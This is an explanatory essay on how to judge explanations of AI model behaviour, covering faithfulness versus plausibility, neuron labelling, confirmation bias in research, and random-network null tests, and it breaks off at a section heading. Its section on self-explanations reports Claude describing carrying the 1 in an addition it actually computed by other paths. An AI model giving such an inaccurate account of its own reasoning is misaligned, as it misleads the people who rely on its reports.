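# How to Judge an Explanation of an AI Model's Behaviour

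## What an explanation of a model's output claims

Interpretability is the study of how to explain machine-learning models in terms that people can understand. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training rather than on instructions that someone wrote line by line. Their developers can see what such a system does without knowing why. An explanation of an output is meant to fill that gap, and it can be a set of highlighted words, a diagram of parts inside the network, or a paragraph that the model itself wrote. These forms of explanation make quite different claims about the model, although they all seem to answer the same question, and evidence that supports one claim may be irrelevant to another. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false but convincing explanation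 gives people unfounded confidence in a system.

### From input to output

A language model works on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous layer's numbers by multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed functions. The multipliers (the "weights") stay the same whatever the input is. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

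A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes them as the long lists of numbers between the words going in and the words coming out. A neuron is a single position in one of these lists, and researchers call it active when its number is high. An attention head is a component that carries information from one token's vector to another's, which is how a pronoun late in an English sentence can affect the Spanish translation of a noun near the start.

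Anyone with a copy of the model can print every activation, and can also overwrite some of them and see how the output changes. A deliberate change to an activation or to the input is called an intervention. In a sense, the full printout completely explains why the model wrote *el* rather than *la*, but no one could learn anything from reading it. Any usable explanation leaves out most of the numbers and makes a claim about the rest.

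### Five kinds of explanation

Highlighted inputs are among the older kinds of explanation. Sun (2026) gives the standard form in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. For an input of *n* tokens, a method returns scores (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), where *a*ᵢ estimates how much token *i* mattered to the output. One way to get the scores is to mask each token in turn and record how much the output changes. Another is to differentiate the output with respect to each input. Madsen and colleagues reason that an input is important if a small change in it makes a big change in the output. If "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" scores highly when a model screens CVs, the employer has reason to investigate.

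A token's score is a claim only about relevance. A high score on "doctor" means that the output depended on the word, but it doesn't show what the network did with it. Scoring each token separately also assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption and take care not to endorse it. The assumption fails in a fact-checking example from Sun, where the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim being tested and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences is what matters, and no score for a single word can express it.

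To build a probe, researchers record a network's internal activations for many sentences, label each sentence for some property (say, whether its subject is a man), and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that this classifier can extract. This does not show that the model uses the information.

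A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for a concept. Sometimes the pattern is one neuron, but single neurons often respond to unrelated things. A popular hypothesis is that networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the patterns overlap. Researchers usually separate them with a sparse autoencoder, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works. An autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce its own input after converting it into an internal code. In the sparse version, training penalises codes with many active entries, so the network represents each activation vector as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary.

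A person or another model labels the dictionary's entries after training, which does not reward the dictionary for being readable. They look at the texts on which an entry is most active and write down what those texts have in common. "This is the Texas feature" is therefore two claims, that the pattern is a real unit in the model's computation and that "Texas" is the right name for it. The name can change even when the measurements do not. For example, *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a story in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researcher Nick Cammarata now argues that a neuron that responds to both cars and cats in an old image-recognition model detects a V shape common to the two, and that a critic at Stanford called the wider thesis little more than a hunch.

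A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out a particular behaviour, typically several features and the connections between them. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, and it answered "Austin". Features for Dallas being in Texas became active before features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the model had simply memorised the answer to the whole question, the swap should not have changed it. A claim about a circuit is causal, and it is stronger than a claim based on a probe or a label alone because it includes a prediction of what will happen when someone alters a part. Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the computation,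 even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

Finally, a model can explain itself, giving its own account in words of why it produced an output. These self-explanations may come after the answer, or before it as a written chain of reasoning. They are easy to produce and read well. Treating one as an explanation means claiming that the words describe the process that produced the answer, and that claim can be false. Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59 and found two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that works out the last digit exactly. But when asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1. Anthropic guesses that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, and learned to do arithmetic separately.

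### Faithfulness, plausibility and fit

The story about carrying the 1 is easy to believe and agrees with the answer, but it is not what happened. Describing a case like this takes three separate words.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness is usually credited to Jacovi and Goldberg, who took the terms from earlier writers but argued that the field kept confusing them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it describes what actually produced the output. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

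They also argue that people's ratings cannot measure faithfulness. If the raters already understood the model well enough to recognise a true account of it, nobody would need the explanation, so ratings measure plausibility instead. They likewise object to scoring explanations against the correct answers to the task, because that brings in people's ideas of what the model should have done. This seems right, since an explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer.

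*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The objection holds up, because a model that gets a question wrong still got there somehow, and an account of how may be perfectly accurate.")*

An explanation's usefulness also doesn't show that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are only plausible and aren't based on any measurement of the model.

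Fit, the third word, is how well an explanation agrees with the observations it was built on. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders isolate it neatly. One copy of a model turns an activation vector *h* into an English description, a second copy turns the description back into a vector *ĥ*, and training rewards the pair for a close match. The score is

1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where E is an average over many activations and *h̄* is the mean activation. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Šekrst and Geld report scores of about 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models, and argue that these show only that the descriptions identify the activations. A passport number identifies a person and describes nothing about them. A private code that the second copy could decode and no human could read would score just as well, which would be fit without plausibility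 or any description of what the activation does. The developers keep the text in readable English by other means, including a penalty for drifting from an initial style. Anthropic itself warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and looks for independent corroboration.

An explanation can also be faithful without matching the recorded outputs or seeming plausible. Suppose a program that records the gender of translated nouns makes frequent mistakes. A true explanation of the translation model will then conflict with the records, and if it is also strange, few people will believe it.

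In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) found that explanations can become more plausible while becoming less faithful. They gave models questions in several languages and asked for an answer, the words in the input that supported it, and a short explanation, either in the input's language or in English. They measured plausibility roughly, by the overlap between the words the model chose and those people had marked. They measured faithfulness by masking the chosen words and counting how often the answer changed. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, asking Qwen2.5-7B to explain in English rather than the input's language raised the overlap for Bengali from 0.375 to 0.507, while for Hindi the share of answers that changed under masking fell from 0.719 to 0.461. Accuracy barely changed. The trade-off did not appear for Chinese, where both measures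 fell.

Official guidance makes a similar distinction. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls an explanation meaningful if its intended recipient understands it, and accurate if it correctly reflects how the system produced its output. Understanding an explanation is a little different from finding it convincing, but neither shows that the explanation is accurate. The report notes that a detailed explanation may be accurate but too hard for most audiences to follow, while a brief one may be clear but leave much out. It also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision.

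### The doctor example

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fit and plausibility are not enough to judge an explanation. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". (The paper describes this as Spanish-to-English translation, but the example is English to Spanish.) The English sentence doesn't specify the doctor's gender, but Spanish grammar requires the translation to. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that is active when the model writes the masculine *el* and helps cause that output.

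The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is choosing gender by profession, a potentially harmful bias. Or it might detect men, in which case its part in choosing *el* implies no bias. Both explanations are plausible and fit the data perfectly, because no sentence in the data distinguishes them. More data of the same kind would not help. This is a small example of non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations satisfy the same criteria equally well.

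Lee and colleagues conclude that only new kinds of input on which the two readings predict different results can show which is right. Their own extra sentence, "the doctor is the man", cannot, because its subject is both a doctor and a man. A sentence about a woman doctor could, because the neuron should be active if it detects doctors and inactive if it detects men. A sentence about a male nurse reverses the predictions. Silencing the neuron while the model translates that sentence would also show whether the masculine form depends on the neuron there. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) builds a general definition on the same idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The result depends heavily on which inputs count as related, since both readings would pass if the inputs were all about male doctors.

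The example overlooks that the original sentence never mentions a man. If the neuron detects men, something earlier in the network must have introduced the information that the person is male, and the word "doctor" is an obvious candidate for the source. So even if the second reading is correct and the neuron isn't biased, the model may still be biased.

A third possibility is that the model uses the masculine by default, whatever the profession. Research on real translation models makes this plausible. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used minimal pairs, sentences identical except for "he" or "she", and counted a pair as correct only if both translations had the right gender. Translating into Italian, the general-purpose model Llama 2 got the gender right in 48.9% of individual sentences but in only 13.1% of pairs, so many of its correct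 answers did not depend on the pronoun. The researchers also replaced the pronoun with "they" to see which gender the models produce without a cue.

*From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) later applied both tests to Spanish. The translation model TowerPlus got 87.0% of pairs right, so it usually used the gender cue, but when the pronoun was "they", which gives no such cue, it chose the masculine 92.8% of the time. The researchers then switched off the attention heads that attended most to the pronoun. In another model, TowerInstruct, switching off six of 1,024 heads flipped 74.7% of correct feminine forms to masculine, but only 6.2% of correct masculine forms to feminine. Switching off randomly chosen heads changed little. This suggests a masculine default that a feminine cue has to override, although the researchers chose the heads for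 their attention to the pronoun and cannot rule out a separate route for masculine signals.

Profession may still matter, however. Removing the heads generally flipped forms that went against a profession's stereotype more often than forms that matched it. When the same researchers had ChatGPT translate a sentence about a housekeeper into Italian in July 2026, it used the feminine *la governante* whether the pronoun was "she" or "he", which a masculine default cannot explain. Separating the default from the profession in the doctor's case would require sentences about many professions with no gender cue, including professions that people associate with women. Nothing in the original data would prompt a researcher to look for such sentences, least of all one who expected to find bias and already had a neuron that seemed to detect doctors. This leaves room for confirmation bias, the tendency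 to seek, notice and accept evidence that favours what one already believes.

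## How researchers' expectations shape explanations

The classic demonstration of confirmation bias is a number puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason gave to 29 people in 1960. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter told each participant that the triple 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule. Participants tried to discover the rule by proposing other triples, and the experimenter said whether each one obeyed it.

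Suppose a participant guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". She tries 8-10-12, 20-22-24 and 100-102-104, and the experimenter says yes to each. She then announces her rule, which is wrong because the hidden rule is any three numbers in increasing order. Every triple that fits her rule also fits the hidden one, so she would have heard yes however many such triples she tried. Trying 1-2-3 would have exposed the mistake, because it breaks her rule but the experimenter would have accepted it.

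Wason compared how many of each participant's tests conflicted with their current guess and how many fitted it. The six people whose first announcement was correct had averaged 1.79 conflicting tests for each fitting one. Those whose first announcement was wrong had averaged 0.24, meaning about one in five of their tests conflicted with their guess.

The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that it isn't always a mistake to test triples that fit one's guess. If the guess were "any increasing numbers" and the true rule were "even numbers going up by two", then 1-5-9 would fit the guess, but the experimenter would say no, which would refute it. The strategy fails when the true rule is broader than the guess, and nobody knows beforehand whether it is. A researcher who labels a feature "Texas" and then tests it only on more sentences about Texas will never learn that it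 responds to every southern state.

### Choosing a behaviour and a dataset

When choosing a behaviour to explain, it is natural for interpretability researchers to pick one for which they already have a mechanism in mind. Work on genomics suggests how much this choice matters. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five explanation methods on models that predict whether a particular protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists have mapped many of the real binding sites, so the team could measure the overlap between the region a method scored highest and the true site, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

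For CTCF, a protein that binds a long and distinctive sequence, every method had a median overlap above 0.5 on one of the models. On the same model, medians for the proteins MAX and GATA1 were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, and most scores for SP1 and TBP were close to zero. Anyone who had studied only CTCF would have concluded that the methods work. The team had chosen MAX as a second easy case, one where any valid method had to succeed, and they reported that this expectation failed.

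Low overlap with the binding site doesn't prove that an explanation is false. SP1 binds in regions rich in the DNA letters G and C, and a model might predict binding from their G and C content alone. An explanation that ignored the binding site would then describe the model correctly, even if it looked odd to a biologist.

The dataset can also shape an explanation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran many sentences through the model, sorted them by how strongly they activated a chosen neuron, and read the top ones. When they used 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 in the final layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a reasonable label.

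Then the researchers tried 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia on the same model. The top sentences now began with dates and described events, such as talks about a football stadium and a pilot ramming a German bomber. In a sample from novels, the top sentences described characters pulling out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

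The cause is partly geometric. BERT converts each sentence into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a neuron corresponds to one direction in that space. The sentences that activate the neuron most are the points farthest in that direction. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within the space, neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. The farthest points in almost any direction will therefore be a group of similar sentences, but a different group for each dataset.

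### Reading the examples

If that account is right, directions chosen at random should look meaningful too. Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look at sets of ten sentences and record any pattern. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. A readable pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a real unit of the model's computation. (Entire networks with random weights pose a similar problem, to which the next section turns.)

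The sets of randomly drawn sentences are a check on the annotators. Both of a set's annotators saw a pattern in only 14% of these sets, but in another 38% only one did. So at least one annotator saw a pattern in about half the sets, even though there was nothing in particular to find. Some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others, with the six ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

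BERT's neurons do carry some meaning, though. The researchers checked pairs of neurons and common tokens. In 1.9% of the pairs, the token became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four datasets. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset, but in almost none across all four. The top ten sentences are a bad place to look for these trends, because similar sentences cluster there for other reasons.

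### Naming what the examples share

Findings like these helped turn researchers away from single neurons and towards sparse autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that this was a mistake he helped make. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition model in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into too few neurons, and thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now says that no later neuron retrieves it, that this was the only such circuit they published, and that he never saw another.

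If he is right, researchers who expected a tangle saw one on very little evidence. Confirmation bias favours whatever people already believe, whether pessimistic or hopeful.

The neuron that responds to both cats and cars is a harder case, because researchers did try to find a common property. The LessWrong post *what are polysemantic neurons* explains that if the neuron detected "sleekness", images generated to activate it should include snakes and ferrets, but they showed only cats and cars. This counts against sleekness, but less strongly against the V shape that Cammarata now proposes, because people who sort pictures by the objects in them would write down "cat" and "car" even if every picture contained a V. His proposal can be tested in the same way, since V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars should also activate the neuron if he is right.

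A neuron can also seem to mix unrelated concepts because researchers examined only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) list the BERT result among the reasons the field gave up on neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the fourth Gospel. The inputs have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This measure would not detect a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts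 on different occasions.

The opposite expectation has its own risks. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that around 90% of neurons, counting the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range separately, have one main job, and another 7% have two related jobs. But he uses "related" loosely. One of his examples is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He accepts that the percentages depend on the threshold. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise accept in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, that whether a neuron has one meaning or several can depend on what counts as one concept.

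Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, as *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports. Nanda's objection seems more telling, because people who expect order can find a relation between almost any two things, as BERT's annotators did with random sentences. A high score for neurons therefore means little until researchers have scored random directions the same way. Tigges and colleagues include random directions as a baseline.

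### Choosing a method and reporting the result

After choosing a behaviour and a dataset, a researcher has to choose a method, and that choice can determine the explanation. Zhou and colleagues ran their five methods on the same models and the same DNA, and compared how each ranked the positions in a sequence. The two methods that agreed most had an average rank correlation of 0.373, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no agreement. Another pair averaged −0.021.

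For each pair of methods, they also took the twenty positions that each method ranked highest, and divided the number of positions on both lists by the number on at least one. The pair that agreed most scored 0.494, which means the two lists shared about 13 positions. The team describes this as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which slightly understates the overlap. The methods could disagree without all being wrong, because they may measure different things. One changes a single DNA letter at a time, and another adds up gradients. But if a paper uses one method and gives no reason for choosing it, readers can't tell what its results measure.

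Zhou and colleagues used a language model to extract details from 3,575 genomics papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of them checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the model's answers. They found that 86% of the papers used a single explanation method. Nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them, and 2.81% tested them in a laboratory. Most reported one to three successful examples, usually without stating whether there had been others.

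Even an unreliable method can produce a few good examples. One that finds the true binding site in one of every twenty sequences will produce about three good examples from sixty. In the survey, a "success" was an explanation that matched what biologists already knew. By that standard, an explanation that correctly showed the model doing something unexpected would count as a failure, and might not be recorded at all.

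### Letting people judge

Researchers often test an explanation on people who had no part in the study, but those people have expectations too. Psychologists use the term belief bias for the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is instead of by its logic. For example, if animals can't fly and birds are animals, then birds can't fly. This argument is valid, but people reject it more often than the same argument about cats.

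González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, looked for this effect in a common test of explanations, which asks people to predict what a model will answer. They recruited 123 online workers and used two models that answer questions about a passage. One was right about 75% of the time. The other simply took the last word of the question and returned the first place it occurred in the passage. Some workers saw no explanation. Others saw the ten most important words highlighted, as ranked by either plain gradients (how sensitive the output is to each word) or integrated gradients (that sensitivity added up along a path from a blank input to the real one).

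Workers without explanations predicted the silly model's answer only 16% of the time. They gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, even though they saw the model's actual answer after every attempt. Both kinds of highlighting helped a great deal, but which was better depended on the model. Workers predicted the good model's answer 84% of the time with integrated gradients and 79% with plain gradients. For the silly model, plain gradients led to more accurate predictions, at 69% compared with 58%. Most earlier studies had used only good models, where workers can score well by answering the question themselves. In a study of that kind, integrated gradients would have scored higher.

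The researchers discarded each worker's first 15 answers after noticing that accuracy rose at about that point. The choice is defensible, and they also report the full data, but preregistration is meant to settle such choices before anyone has seen the results.

In a second experiment, 48 workers looked at highlights from two models and picked the model they thought would perform better. When one model was good and the other silly, they chose correctly 95% of the time with integrated gradients and 89% with plain gradients, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the weaker model was mediocre instead, accuracy fell to 52% with integrated gradients, about chance, but was 85% with plain gradients. In half of the responses about integrated gradients in this second comparison, workers complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and colleagues point out that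 those highlights might still be the more faithful ones.

Even a good score may have nothing to do with the explanation. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) tested explanations against a placebo in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. Their 796 participants saw bar charts of what supposedly mattered to two models that predict Airbnb prices, and chose the model they thought was more accurate. Some participants saw the placebo, which was bars of random numbers. The rest saw bars from ridge or lasso regression, two simple models whose own weights serve as the explanation, or from SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among its inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The sparse version of the data had eight extra features, most of them categorical.

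| Data | Random (placebo) | Ridge | Lasso | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 49.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 52.6 |
| Sparse | 60.2 | 46.7 | 54.3 | 69.5 |
| Overall | 54.8 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 61.6 |

Random bars contain no information about either model, yet on the sparse data people who saw them were right 60.2% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that participants ignored the bars and, against instructions, picked whichever model showed the smaller error on screen. That shortcut gives the right answer in five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, which is very close to the observed rates, although the team says confirming this would take another experiment. Without the placebo, a researcher who believed in SHAP could have compared its 69.5% with the 50% expected from guessing and claimed a benefit of almost 20 points, when the benefit over random bars was about 9.

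### Automated researchers

Language models now do some of this work. Tigges and colleagues use AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions. An agent may still choose its tests badly, even though it has no career that depends on the result.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave language models a version of Wason's puzzle with various hidden rules, such as that all three numbers are odd or that the middle one is the largest. Each game began with a triple that fitted four different rules, and the model had up to 45 turns to test new triples and guess the hidden rule. They tested eight models but count them as eleven, because three played both with and without a written chain of reasoning before each answer.

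All eleven models favoured tests that fitted their current guess, with ratios of guess-breaking to fitting tests between 0.14 and 0.72. They solved between 6% and 73% of the games, and models that ran more guess-breaking tests tended to solve more. However, turning on written reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 41% even though its tests became more one-sided, with the ratio falling from 0.50 to 0.14.

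The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. One tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The other asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. The paper reports that these instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, which matches the averages for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the other five models, the first instruction raised the average from about 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

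The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are much more capable, so the success rates are out of date. It is unclear whether current models still prefer tests that fit their guesses. This matters for work on neurons, which can have more than one role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes. An agent that guessed "Colorado" and kept trying sentences about Colorado could easily miss the second role.

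### When favouring a hypothesis is efficient

Some researchers think confirmation bias doesn't entirely deserve its poor reputation. One old defence is that people with limited attention do better to concentrate on one hypothesis than to consider several at once. In *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026) prove that a biased choice of evidence is the best one possible under certain conditions.

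In their model, someone must decide between two hypotheses and gives the second a probability *p* of being true. Before deciding, they may put a yes-or-no question to one source, choosing from many with different slants, like newspapers with different editorial lines. An angle *θ* represents the source's slant, and *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ represent the two hypotheses. If hypothesis *k* is true, the source answers yes with probability

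*b*ₖ(*θ*) = cos²((*θ* − *θ*ₖ)/2)

A person who accepts hypothesis 2 when the source answers yes and hypothesis 1 when it answers no will be wrong with probability *p*(1 − *b*₂) + (1 − *p*)*b*₁. The slant that minimises this probability is neutral when *p* is one half and moves towards *θ*₂ as *p* approaches 1, so the best source leans towards the hypothesis the person already thinks more likely.

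The advantage builds up over repeated questions. If *π* is the probability of hypothesis 2 after an answer, their formula implies that

*π*(1 − *π*) = *p*(1 − *p*) cos²((*θ*₂ − *θ*₁)/2)

whichever answer came back. Each question therefore shrinks the remaining doubt by the same factor, and the person needs to remember only the latest answer. With the angles that Brody and colleagues use as their example, the factor is about 0.85. Starting from even odds, the chance of error works out at about 31% after one question and 5% after ten.

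The optimal bias is much more defensible than the habit in Wason's puzzle, because it favours tests that the preferred hypothesis could fail. A source placed exactly at *θ*₂ is certain to give a yes if hypothesis 2 is true, so a single no disproves the hypothesis. In Wason's puzzle, the participant who proposed 8-10-12 would have heard yes under both her own rule and the true one, so she could not have learned anything from the answer.

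The proof also depends on conditions that interpretability research doesn't meet. It requires exactly two hypotheses, one of them true, but in the doctor example a masculine default was a third possibility that neither original reading covered. The person must know how likely each answer is under each hypothesis, and nobody knows this for a neuron whose function is still in question. The mathematics also allows for sources whose answers have no joint probability distribution, as with some measurements in quantum physics, where making one measurement rules out making another. This doesn't apply to a neural network, because anyone with a copy can record all its activations on any input and compare them.

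The proof has fairly modest implications for labelling neurons. It makes sense to begin with inputs on which a proposed label predicts strong activity, because inactivity would count against the label. But the proof doesn't justify stopping there or leaving the failures out of the paper, because the person it models takes every negative result into account.

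## Testing whether a method also explains random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Bennett, Baird and colleagues report in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* that a standard analysis still found an 81-cubic-millimetre cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

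The error was statistical. A scan consists of small blocks called voxels, typically about 130,000 of them, and the software tests each one separately for a change in signal when the photographs appear. The team used a threshold of *p* < 0.001, which noise alone will pass in about one voxel out of a thousand. In a typical scan with nothing to find, the expected number of false positives is therefore

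130,000 × 0.001 = 130

If the voxels were independent, the chance of getting no false positives would be 0.999¹³⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. Neighbouring voxels are correlated, which doesn't change the expected number of false positives but makes them occur in clumps that look like brain regions. The team had required at least three voxels together, and the salmon's scan still met that requirement.

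The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so keeping the chance of any false positive at 5% would require a threshold of about 0.0000004 per voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict corrections and found no active voxels, even when they relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Every major software package included such corrections, but at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had used one.

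The dead salmon made a good subject because everyone already knew there was nothing to find. A null test runs a method on a case like this to see whether it reports a finding anyway. For interpretability, the closest equivalent is a network with the same layers and connections as the real one but with random weights. If a method explains that network just as well, its explanation of the trained network is weak evidence about anything the network learned, because the method would probably have given the same result even if the network had learned nothing.

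### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, gave BERT random weights and ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence and extracted the principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. Some components correlated with whether the review was positive or negative (*p* < 0.05). A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

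These two findings probably have different causes. The correlations repeat the error in the salmon study, since one comparison in twenty will pass that threshold by chance. The team deliberately did not correct for multiple comparisons, and expected that doing so would remove the correlations.

The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because the probe really does beat guessing and correcting for multiple comparisons won't rule it out. An untrained BERT assigns each word a random vector, but it uses the same vector every time the word appears. Enough of this information survives the random layers for a classifier to detect which words a sentence contains. The classifier can then learn from labelled examples that sentences containing "dreadful" tend to be negative, even though the network has only preserved information about which words are present.

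Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the trained network with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher picks a score *T*, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. They then randomise the weights, repeat the whole analysis, and do this *B* times. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of random networks with *T* at least as high as the trained network's) / (*B* + 1)

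With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The team applied this test to three kinds of published probing result. For sentiment, now with 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the 100 random networks. At a 5% threshold, a layer fails only if at least five of the random networks match or beat it. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its lead over the random networks was growing in the later layers, and a larger or harder set of sentences might have shown a significant difference.

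For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only the middle layers remained significantly better than the random networks, and their margin over those networks was much smaller than their margin over guessing. The third experiment concerned a well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world, because a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude off the activations for its name. The team used a small model called Pythia-160m, kept its trained word vectors, and randomised only the layers that process them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, while the trained layers did slightly better, finishing about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. So the trained layers contribute to the map, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

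### Highlights that ignore the model

An earlier version of the check tested saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of the classifier Inception v3 in stages, from the output back towards the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so any map that depended on that learning should have changed.

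Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back, and from Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, showed no change however much of the network was random. The maps that failed looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. An outline of a bird is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird" whether or not the network can recognise birds.

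In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, which removed any real link between image and label. They trained networks to over 95% accuracy on the shuffled labels, which the networks could reach only by memorising. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to assigning random diagnoses to CT scans, where an explanation that stays the same wasn't explaining the link between scan and diagnosis.

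Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on how one compares the maps. After several stages of randomisation, the bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute importance still resembled the original. But when the researchers took account of sign (whether a pixel counted for or against the answer), the correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradients are, and a person comparing the maps by eye would probably misjudge the result.

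### Probes that memorise

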